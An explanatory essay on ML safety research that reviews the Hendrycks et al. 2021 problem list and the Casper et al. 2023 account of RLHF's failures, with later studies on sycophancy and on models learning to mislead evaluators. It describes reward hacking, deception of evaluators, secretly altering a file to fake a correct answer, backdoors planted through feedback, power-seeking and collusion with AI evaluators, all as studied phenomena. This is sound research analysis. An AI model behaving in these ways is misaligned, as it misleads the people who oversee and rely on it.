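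Better optimisation makes this worse. Suppose a network scores possible actions. A good action is worth 10 and scores 10, but the network mistakenly gives a score of 12 to one of thousands of worthless actions. A weak system that tries only a handful of actions will probably miss the mistake and may well settle on the good action. A strong system that tries them all will choose the worthless one. Searching for the highest score also means searching for the network's errors, so the network needs to withstand the system it is training, much as a spam filter needs to withstand spammers. The reward model in RLHF is a proxy of this kind.

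Even a proxy that nobody games can become outdated, because people change their minds about what is right. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building systems that can reason about ethics at an expert level, beginning with one that does well in the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school students. They also suggest estimating the quality of philosophical work by training models to predict each paper's effect on later literature. This proposal is odd, because the same discussion uses academics who chase citation statistics as an example of proxy gaming.

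Finally, pursuing an objective can have effects that are not part of the objective and that the system's owner did not intend. Some online platforms used clicks as a measure of enjoyment and ended up with addicted users. The suggested remedies extend the 2016 work on side effects. Systems could be designed to favor actions that are easy to reverse, leave alone anything whose value is unclear, obey fixed constraints, or balance several values so that none dominates.

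### Systemic safety

A well-designed model can still do harm if criminals control the computer it runs on or its owners make reckless decisions. The proposed research on systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose two examples but allowed for others, including auditing tools for regulators.

#### AI for cyber defence

Machine learning systems inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary software they depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected models to change the balance between attack and defence. Hacking took specialised skill in 2021, but a model finetuned for hacking might let anyone do it. They called the severity of this risk speculative, but noted that neural networks were rapidly learning to write code and that very little research applied deep learning to security.

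"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called for models that detect intruders and impersonators, find vulnerabilities and eventually write the patches. It also proposed a system that predicts an attacker's next steps. Researchers could judge this system by how early it warns of attacks, how many of its warnings are correct, how many attacks it misses and how well it explains the danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend techniques that are "clearly defensive", but some of their suggestions meet this condition better than others. An intrusion detector is of little use to attackers, while a program that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both sides. Whether it helps defenders depends on who runs it first and how quickly they can install a fix. Automatic patching matters because a defender who finds flaws faster than they can be fixed has mainly produced a list that attackers could use.

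#### AI forecasting

The other example is better judgment among political and military leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons are reliable technology, yet misunderstandings during the Cold War brought humanity close to catastrophe several times. They propose systems that forecast events over the following months or years, and advisory systems that point out risks, relevant precedents and options that decision-makers have missed. They describe the approach as speculative.

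Forecasting has the advantage of a clear test. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to score lower than that.

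Waiting for events to unfold is slow, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest asking models to predict past events using only information from before they happened. A language model's pretraining data may include the outcome, even if later news is removed from the material supplied with the question. A fair test therefore needs events from after the model's training data ends, so some waiting is still necessary. The pivotal events that interest the researchers most are also rare, and a good score on hundreds of routine questions may reveal little about how a model would perform in a crisis. They add that leaders could rely too heavily on an accurate tool or take greater risks because they have one.

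### One assistant, four areas

An imaginary assistant that reads its owner's messages and pays bills from the owner's bank account would face a robustness problem if the bank changed its currency or account format, or if a thief sent a forged invoice designed to fool it. A monitoring system could hold any unusually large payment to a new recipient until the owner approves it. The owner can trust the assistant's estimate that an invoice is 70% likely to be genuine only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the invoices given that estimate are genuine.

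The alignment problem arises without a thief or an unusual event. If told to keep the month-end balance as high as possible, the assistant might delay the rent until the first of the next month, which meets the target but means the owner pays a late fee. Systemic safety covers the case where the assistant does everything right but criminals break into the owner's computer and take over the account.

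The areas overlap in more realistic cases. A forged invoice tests the assistant's robustness, but an anomaly detector might also stop the payment. An adversary could plant a backdoor that makes the assistant send money abroad whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* places backdoors under monitoring because the task is to find them.

Of the four areas, robustness and alignment overlap most. Suppose the developer trains the assistant using a second network that scores how well each payment serves the owner. A thief who finds an invoice that this network overrates has found an adversarial example. If the assistant finds the same error during training and learns to make such payments, it is gaming a proxy. Both cases exploit the same flaw in the scoring network and have the same main remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the robustness of a learned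 objective as an alignment problem, but for methods they refer the reader to their earlier discussion of adversaries. The four areas are more useful as a list of work to do than as a classification of failures.

Hendrycks and colleagues see the areas as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If each of four layers misses 10% of threats and the misses are independent, only 0.01% get through all four. If the layers share the same blind spots, as many as 10% could get through. Shared blind spots are likely when the layers are neural networks. For example, an invoice that deceives the assistant may well deceive an anomaly detector trained on similar data. Hendrycks and colleagues call their picture highly simplified, and its largest simplification is the assumption that the layers fail independently.

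### Risk analysis and changes of wording

An appendix to the paper relates each problem to the risks and hazards it might reduce. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their four types of risk from a Department of Defense framework. Three concern the near term: whether a single system works reliably, whether an organisation can operate it safely, and whether the institutions that shape its use can act in an informed and prudent way. The fourth covers the same matters further in the future. They judged that every problem on their list is relevant to future risk.

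The 2021 paper also names five kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence (dangers that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine), long tails, and adversaries and deception. These categories overlap by design. The 1987 stock market crash, for example, was a long-tail event that a few people foresaw, so it was a known unknown to them and an unknown unknown to nearly everyone else.

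Another table rates each problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability on three levels. For importance, the lowest level is for problems whose solution would reduce the risk of catastrophes, the middle level is for those that bear directly on potential permanent catastrophes, and the top level is for those that bear on the more plausible permanent ones. Existential risk was therefore close to central in how the group ranked its problems, although the main text leaves it largely implicit.

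The ratings are meant to help an additional researcher decide where to start. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if everyone followed the ratings, the neglected problems would quickly become crowded. A well-studied problem can also have a neglected part. By 2021, adversarial robustness had attracted more research than the other safety problems, but robustness to unforeseen attacks had attracted little.

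The December 2021 version describes robustness, monitoring and alignment in almost the same way as the later text. Apart from the change from "external" to "systemic" safety, the most interesting revision is in the summary. The December version describes alignment as "steering ML systems", whereas the abstract posted with the final version describes it as "reducing inherent model hazards". The new phrase fits the appendix's division of risk. It is also broader, since a model can be hazardous in itself for reasons unrelated to how anyone tries to steer it, though the problems listed under alignment remained mostly about objectives.

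## The 2023 paper: where learning from human feedback can fail

The 2021 paper warned that a system that strongly optimises a proxy will find the proxy's errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is the reward model, and Casper and colleagues trace the sources of its errors and what happens to them during training. RLHF has roots in revealed preference theory, in which economists infer people's goals from their choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the present version in 2017.

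The 2023 paper describes 23 problems, of which it labels 13 tractable and ten fundamental.

### The method in three equations

Developers begin by drawing outputs from the original model and asking people about them:

xᵢ ∼ π_θ,  yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ)

Here π_θ is the original model, with parameters θ. Each example xᵢ contains one or more of the model's outputs, often a pair of conversations. H is a person whose wishes supposedly follow some reward function, and yᵢ is that person's feedback, such as "the first one is better". The term εᵢ is random noise, since the same person might answer differently on another day.

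Next, developers fit the reward model r̂_φ, with parameters φ, to the resulting dataset D. They choose φ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(D, φ) = Σᵢ ℓ(r̂_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λᵣ(φ)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the scores predict the feedback, and λᵣ is a regulariser, an extra term that discourages the model from fitting quirks of the data. For pairs, the usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers output a to output b:

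P(a preferred to b) = exp(r̂(a)) / (exp(r̂(a)) + exp(r̂(b)))

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the evaluator's choice. Only the difference between scores matters. That difference reflects how consistently people prefer an output, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If everyone finds one output slightly better than the other, it gets an enormous lead.

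Finally, developers train the policy, starting from the original model, to make this average as large as possible:

R(θ_new) = E[r̂_φ(x) + λₚ(θ, θ_new, x)],  with x drawn from the new model

The term λₚ is normally a penalty for drifting from the original model. A common choice is −β ln(π_new(x)/π_θ(x)), where β sets the penalty's strength. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the original's. Without such a penalty, language models have often produced nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

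With this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(x) ∝ π_θ(x) · exp(r̂(x)/β)

The new probability of an output is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Casper and colleagues describe this as a form of Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward model as evidence about good behaviour. Training can also magnify small errors in the scores, because the formula divides each score by β. When β is 0.1, every difference between scores becomes ten times larger.

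In practice, developers repeat the three steps. Casper and colleagues admit that their first equation is wrong in several ways, and they give a replacement in an appendix. The new version includes many people instead of one, lets their answers depend on context, and adds a function for what an evaluator can see, which may be less than what happened. Most of the problems with feedback correspond to one of these corrections.

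### Problems with the feedback

Some of the problems come from how companies hire and pay evaluators. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported hiring a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white. Any biases these groups share can pass into the model. Companies often pay per example, which rewards speed. Some knowledge workers now pass their tasks to chatbots, so the feedback may not be human. A malicious evaluator could plant a backdoor by approving harmful replies whenever a chosen phrase appears. Casper and colleagues did not know how practical that would be, though similar attacks on other finetuning data had worked with very few examples.

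Even a conscientious evaluator may lack the necessary information. In one experiment, people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. They could not tell when the hand was only between the object and the viewer, so it learned to move there and appear to grasp the object. Extra camera angles might have solved that problem, but they would not help with work that is hard to judge. In another group's study, evaluators with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

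RLHF can make such oversights more common because it rewards models for winning evaluators' approval, deserved or not. If evaluators rate confident answers higher, a model can earn reward by sounding confident even when it is wrong. Judging a long conversation also takes much longer than judging a single reply, so developers with a fixed budget tend to collect less feedback on long conversations, and RLHF will probably work less well on them.

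The form of the feedback also matters. Most developers ask which of two outputs is better, and Casper and colleagues give a small example of what this can miss. Evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. They recognise action B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and judge it worth 0. In a direct comparison they therefore prefer A 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into

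r̂(A) − r̂(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

so the reward model favours A. Yet the average value of B is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times that of A. If "overlook" means that B was really worth 10 every time, the mistake is larger still. Comparisons favour a good median, and the median judgment of B is 0.

The last step of training makes this worse. Suppose the original model chooses A and B equally often, which gives an average value of 2.5. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. The trained model then chooses A about 98% of the time, and the average value falls to about 1.05. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's estimates, but it would still wrongly score A above B.

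Asking for numerical scores would fix the problem in this example, since B's scores would average 4. But people find scores harder to give than comparisons, use the scale inconsistently, and are influenced by the order in which the outputs appear. Evaluators can instead correct an output, which takes skill and effort, or label it, which fails if no available label fits. Written comments can carry the most information but are the hardest to turn into a reward, and as of 2023 nobody had done that for a large language model.

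### Problems with the reward model

Even careful, well-informed evaluators may make judgments that do not fit a single scoring function, because what people want depends on context and changes over time. Someone might want short answers at work and long ones at home. A reward model that does not know the setting will learn a compromise between the two, and a mixture of reward functions provably cannot be recovered from pairwise choices without additional context.

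Differences between people raise the same difficulty. Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic reported that evaluators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time, so 63% is not much better than chance. That rate would result if every evaluator shared the same standard and applied it correctly about 75% of the time, or if about a quarter of evaluators reliably wanted the opposite of what the rest wanted. Averaging removes errors in the first case but overrules a minority in the second. Casper and colleagues object that standard methods treat all disagreement as noise, and so in effect assume the first case. The question of whose values a model should follow is covered mainly in the 2024 paper.

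Even perfect labels don't determine a unique reward model. If the better answers in a dataset also happen to be longer, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards quality may fit the data equally well. Their scores differ only on new outputs, and training steers the policy towards outputs where the reward is high, including those where it is mistakenly high, a problem known as reward hacking. Casper and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that proxy rewards immune to this problem are very rare in complex environments, along with experiments in which more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards.

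Developers have trouble detecting a bad reward model because they usually have no true reward to compare it with. If they could write down the true reward, they wouldn't need to learn one. They normally train a policy on the reward model and ask people whether they like the results, which is expensive and noisy. Because human approval is both the training signal and the test, evaluators who miss a fault during training are likely to miss it in the test too.

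### Problems with the policy and with joint training

The remaining problems could arise even with an accurate reward model. Reinforcement learning is unstable, and its results often depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Trained systems also remain vulnerable to attack. Researchers have beaten superhuman game-playing programs by training opponents to exploit them, and users have found many prompts that bypass chatbots' restrictions.

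A policy may also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards if two goals always went together in training. Casper and colleagues mention a hypothetical system trained with RLHF that pursues the mechanism that delivers reward instead of the task. They make a related argument that optimal agents tend to seek power because power helps with many different goals. They suggest that a question-answering model would have an incentive to steer users away from difficult topics. But the theory describes optimal agents, and a finetuned language model is far from optimal, so this is one of the more speculative entries on the list.

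Other faults come from the original model or from reinforcement learning itself. If confident statements in the pretraining text tend to be correct, the reward model may learn to score confidence highly, and the policy will then sound more confident. Training also makes outputs less varied, which researchers call mode collapse. Less variety is sometimes helpful. A model that is 90% sure of an answer should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. In other cases developers want variety, such as a balance of men and women among invented characters. OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-4's stated confidence in its answers less accurate.

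Two problems arise because the reward model and the policy depend on each other. If developers fix the reward model in advance, the policy drifts towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If they keep collecting feedback on the policy's latest outputs, evaluators judge only what the policy currently produces. Features that the reward model overrates become common, while features that it underrates disappear, and evaluators can't correct the scores of features they no longer see. Developers have to decide how often to collect new judgments, because collecting them too often wastes effort, but waiting too long lets the policy drift towards outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Possible warning signs include a growing KL divergence and disagreement among several separately trained reward models.

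### Tractable and fundamental

An appendix to the 2023 paper gives a short reason for each label, summarised here. It calls five of the decisions "marginal".

| Stage | Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Feedback | Evaluators with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
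| Feedback | Evaluators who poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Feedback | Simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions, though mistakes never stop entirely |
| Feedback | Evaluators who lack relevant information | Tractable | Show them everything the policy can observe |
| Feedback | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Human ability is limited |
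| Feedback | Evaluators whom models can mislead | Fundamental | People remain fallible, especially under pressure from optimisation |
| Feedback | Biased choice of examples | Tractable | Better data curation |
| Feedback | Trade-off between cost and quality | Fundamental | Good, varied examples take more effort |
| Feedback | Trade-off between rich and efficient feedback | Fundamental | Richer feedback takes more effort |
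| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modelling helps but cannot capture all context |
| Reward model | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | A limit of alignment in general |
| Reward model | Poor generalisation from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Finite data; conditions of use differ from training |
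| Reward model | Reward hacking of an imperfect proxy | Fundamental | Possible whenever the reward model is imperfect |
| Reward model | Difficult and expensive evaluation | Tractable | Thorough and expensive evaluation |
| Policy | Difficulty of reinforcement learning | Tractable | Better methods |
| Policy | Vulnerability to adversaries | Tractable (marginal) | Robust training helps, though guarantees have been out of reach |
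| Policy | Poor behaviour in use despite correct rewards | Fundamental (marginal) | Finite data; conditions of use differ from training |
| Policy | Tendency of optimal agents to seek power | Fundamental | Power is useful to agents |
| Policy | Biases from the pretrained model | Tractable | Better base models |
| Policy | Mode collapse | Tractable | Training that matches a desired spread of outputs |
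| Joint training | Shifts in the data caused by the policy | Tractable | Simultaneous training and other strategies |
| Joint training | Balancing efficiency against overfitting | Tractable | Better training methods |

The definition of "fundamental" contains what must be a misprint. In both the main text and the appendix, Casper and colleagues write that better RLHF can alleviate many of the fundamental problems but "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". They then write that developers should "as a result" avoid RLHF or compensate for the problems, which makes sense only if they meant "could not". In their closing discussion, they write that RLHF cannot fully solve the fundamental problems. Casper's September 2023 summary of the paper also describes problems that "cannot fully be solved" and that developers must avoid or offset in other ways.

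A problem that is fundamental in this sense may still be solvable, though leaving RLHF wouldn't necessarily help. A method that didn't depend on human judgment might escape the limits of human ability, but it would still have to learn from finite data and serve people who disagree with each other. The appendix describes the diversity problem as a limit of AI alignment itself rather than of RLHF in particular.

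The labels also rest on two different standards. Developers can reduce both simple mistakes and poor generalisation but can't eliminate either, yet the first counts as tractable because they can reduce it and the second as fundamental because they can't eliminate it. If tractable problems were only those developers could eliminate, adversarial attacks should join the fundamental group, since nobody has achieved practical guarantees against them. If developers only had to be able to reduce a problem, several fundamental problems would become tractable. The labels work better as practical advice. Developers can reasonably try to improve the existing process when a problem is tractable, but they should expect some of a fundamental problem to remain and plan other safeguards around it.

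### Later evidence on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. The 2023 paper mentions it under one problem labeled tractable, biased evaluators, and two labeled fundamental, misled evaluators and power-seeking, which shows how hard the labels are to apply. Casper and colleagues reported that RLHF could amplify sycophancy but that RLHF's role in causing it was unclear.

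*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known later study, by Sharma and colleagues. They concluded that sycophancy is a general property of models trained with RLHF. They analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. Other studies in the same summary found that some models complied with illogical medical requests in up to 100% of cases, and that some endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable.

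The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that sycophancy can get through a leading company's checks, but weaker evidence about which part of training was responsible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the research as a whole, describing the evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the possible causes. It proposes that biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then produces a policy that magnifies the bias.

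The formula for the best policy shows how the last part can work. Suppose the original model agrees with users half the time, and evaluators prefer agreement in 55% of otherwise equal comparisons, a preference too slight for most of them to notice in themselves. The reward model will then score agreement about 0.2 higher than disagreement. With β = 0.1, the trained policy agrees about 88% of the time.

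Researchers disagree about whether better RLHF could prevent this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that it could not, because asking which response is better reduces a person's complicated preferences to a single choice. That choice still reflects agreement, a simple surface feature that correlates with perceived quality, and according to the paper no amount of preference data would remove its influence. The argument is convincing for additional data from the same kind of evaluator answering the same question, but less so for better data, since evaluators who check facts before choosing could weaken the link between agreement and reward.

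*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers more hope. It changes the training objective so that agreement cannot rise above its level before training, and picks the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The original model's sycophancy remains. Developers also have to know in advance that they need to control agreement, so the method doesn't protect against biases nobody has identified.

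### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that RLHF teaches models to fool people without anyone intending it. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 one. The researchers gave models two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

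Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgments of answers and arguments for that task, and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest available tests, because a pilot study showed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. They then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

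| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. In the first row of the table, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. After training, the models' wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments, and their faulty programs were harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer judging the programs after RLHF than before, so laziness does not explain the result.

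Faults in the experiment might explain its results. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes an examination of the code by Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, with advice from Micah Carroll, a co-author of the 2023 paper. They found that the training software had cut the passages to 482 tokens. They estimate that this left the model without enough information to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and Fluri repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

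The critics then repaired the general-reward version by switching to a newer model, having it reason in writing before answering, and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, and the reward hacking disappeared. To isolate the effect of the passages, they kept the other changes but shortened and withheld the passages as before. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. The programming task also had shortened inputs for roughly a third of its problems, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

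*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may face the same limits. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is reasonable to study, but the team's original paper had presented its method as standard practice and did not mention the shortened inputs or the withheld passage.

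The corrected experiment only partly fits the 2023 paper's division between tractable and fundamental problems. Casper and colleagues call missing information tractable because developers can supply it, and supplying it let the model learn to answer correctly. But missing information does not explain the reward hacking, which stopped even without the full passages, and the critics did not test which of their other changes was responsible. Showing that people are fundamentally open to deception would require a study where both the reward model and the evaluators have the information they need and the evaluators still get worse. The programming result comes closer than the reading results, but it is based on ten students.

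*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a related experiment on missing information. A model earned a high reward for giving a desirable answer and secretly altering a file to make the answer appear true. Reinforcement learning then made such behaviour more likely. The obvious remedy is again to show evaluators the file, but if an assistant changes thousands of files, evaluators may not be able to read them all.

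### Reward hacking outside the laboratory

Less subtle reward hacking is well established. Wen and colleagues list a summarising model that scored high on an automatic measure with barely readable text, and a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site that wrote longer but worse replies. A person reading the output could see that something had gone wrong in both cases, so a developer who samples a few replies would probably catch these failures. Persuasive errors can get past the developer as well.

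There is less evidence from products on the market because companies rarely publish their training records. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. A user who presses a thumbs-up button may be rewarding a pleasant conversation, while a paid evaluator has instructions and can be asked to check facts. Training on users' reactions therefore brings back some of the problems that the 2023 paper considered tractable.

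### What changes when developers replace parts of RLHF

Christiano described RLHF in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. Developers have since changed or replaced each of RLHF's main parts, and the 2023 paper discusses early versions of several alternatives.

#### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If π* ∝ π_θ · exp(r̂/β), then the reward must be

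r̂(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π_θ(x)) + a constant

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, because only differences in reward matter. Developers can then train the policy directly on pairs in which people preferred a to b, by minimising

−ln σ(β ln(π_new(a)/π_θ(a)) − β ln(π_new(b)/π_θ(b)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training becomes ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, with no reinforcement learning. That avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, and the difficulties of training two models together largely disappear.

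DPO learns from the same comparisons, so the problems in them remain. In the example with actions A and B, the same evaluators and the same β lead DPO to the same policy, which chooses A about 98% of the time. Most of the problems DPO removes are ones the 2023 paper calls tractable. DPO has no separate reward model, so it falls outside the paper's definition of RLHF, but it still does almost nothing about the fundamental problems, which RLHF cannot solve. The one exception is the argument about power-seeking, which applies less directly to DPO because it concerns reinforcement learning agents.

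#### Feedback from AI

Developers can also use another model to give the feedback, usually with written instructions about what to prefer. This costs less than human feedback and reduces the problems of tired or malicious evaluators. It may also help with hard tasks, if one model can point out errors in another's work that a person would miss. Research programmes such as debate, in which models argue against each other before a human judge, build on this possibility.

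Casper and colleagues are cautious about AI feedback. In three sets of experiments they cite, people disagreed with it in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. The policy and the model supervising it may also share weaknesses that people lack, so the same trick could fool both. The method also requires a trustworthy model from the start, which is what developers were trying to produce. People still write the instructions and supply the supervising model's training data, so their biases can enter the process earlier, where they are harder to see.

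#### Rewards that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgment with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. This removes both the human evaluators and the learned reward model, so flattery and false confidence no longer increase the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards.

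The main programming experiment shows how a weak check can fail. Its reward was also automatic, but it used only the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The trained models wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the human evaluators thought to run, typically three to five. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, yet the evaluator would still have rated it higher. With an automatic reward, the people who write the tests can overlook errors just as evaluators can.

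Many of the qualities people want from a chatbot cannot be checked automatically. A computer can check whether a sum is right, but not whether advice to a grieving person was kind or a summary of a political dispute was fair. A developer who uses automatic checks for mathematics and code still needs another source of judgment for these qualities, and most of the problems with human feedback apply to them.

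## The 2023 paper: added safeguards and company disclosure

RLHF cannot fully solve the problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental, so they recommend adding other safeguards. This approach, which they call defence in depth, combines several safety measures that fail in different circumstances. They also ask companies to disclose how they carry out RLHF so that outsiders can judge which problems a model is likely to have.

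### Safeguards that fail separately

As with the 2021 paper's layers of Swiss cheese, the benefit depends on whether the safeguards share blind spots. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful outputs together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spot. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two checks with the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

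where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, 5.5% of harmful outputs get through. The developer would do better to replace the second check with a worse one that misses 20% independently of the first, because only 2% would then get past both.

Casper and colleagues concede that safeguards with uncorrelated failures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. For example, a filter trained on human labels learns from finite data and fallible people, just as a reward model does, so it may let through the same persuasive falsehood that the reward model scored too highly.

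Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this worry applies by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be aligned. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the conditions. Feedback from AI is vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between the model and its AI evaluator, so adding it to RLHF may provide little extra protection. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. Representation engineering finds the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and alters it. The only weakness they clearly assigned to both techniques is that a model may generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

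They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than measurement. It can identify conditions in which two techniques might both fail, but cannot give a value for ρ.

Defence in depth has since become stated company policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and cites the July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as a reason not to rely only on isolating models.

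### Understanding, improving and complementing RLHF

Casper and colleagues suggest that researchers could understand RLHF better by studying how people give feedback, how to combine conflicting preferences, and how a trained model behaves in the worst case. They also suggest analysing RLHF as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI system pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The system can then choose to ask the person about it.

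Suppose an assistant is booking a seat for a traveller, and the seat is worth 10 to her if it is the kind she wants and 0 if it isn't. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants an aisle seat, so booking one without asking is worth 6 on average. If the annoyance of being asked takes away 1, asking first is worth 9. Asking stops being worthwhile once the assistant is more than 90% sure. A developer could use the same reasoning to decide which outputs are worth an evaluator's time.

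Other methods would improve RLHF itself. Evaluators could mark the faulty part of an answer or score accuracy and relevance separately. They could also judge each step of the work, a method called process-based supervision. Suppose a model asked for 15% of 80 writes 15% as 0.2, then miscalculates 0.2 × 80 as 12. The two errors cancel, so an evaluator who checks only the final answer will reward bad reasoning. Checking each step avoids this, but the feedback costs more.

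Developers can also make the policy avoid situations unlike those the reward model has seen. Co-author Tomasz Korbak and others had argued for using a reward model earlier, to filter, weight or label the pretraining text. The language model could then learn good behaviour from the start instead of having to unlearn bad behaviour.

Developers can combine RLHF with other safeguards. They can search for prompts that produce harmful outputs and train the model to resist them, test for dangerous abilities, and invite outside auditors. They can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check how it reaches its decisions.

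These methods differ in how likely they are to fail in the same cases as RLHF. A developer can train against a harmful output only after someone recognises that it is harmful, so this method may miss the subtle errors that RLHF misses. Interpretability is among the most likely to fail in different cases because it doesn't depend on whether an output looks good to a person. But Casper and colleagues called the problem of producing understandable explanations of AI behaviour unsolved, so interpretability was also among the least ready of these methods.

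### What companies should disclose

Casper and colleagues argue that more openness would show how carefully a company checks its models, help outsiders hold the company to account, and let researchers track progress on RLHF's problems. They list 11 items that companies should disclose to the public, auditors, or both when training models with RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical uses.

The table compares the list with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards. "Not found" means that neither the card's account of training and crowd workers nor any of its section headings covers the item.

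| Area | What to disclose | Reason | Claude Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and its data | Reveals biases that pretraining may cause | Partly disclosed |
| Human feedback | How the company selected and trained evaluators | Shows the risk that they are malicious, unrepresentative or incapable | Partly disclosed |
| Human feedback | How it chose examples for feedback, and any protection against poisoning if they came from the public | Lets others check whether the examples were representative and included enough attacks | Not found |
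| Human feedback | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Suggests risks from feedback that is too scarce or carries too little information | Partly disclosed |
| Human feedback | Quality control and agreement between evaluators | Shows whether the controls worked | Not found |
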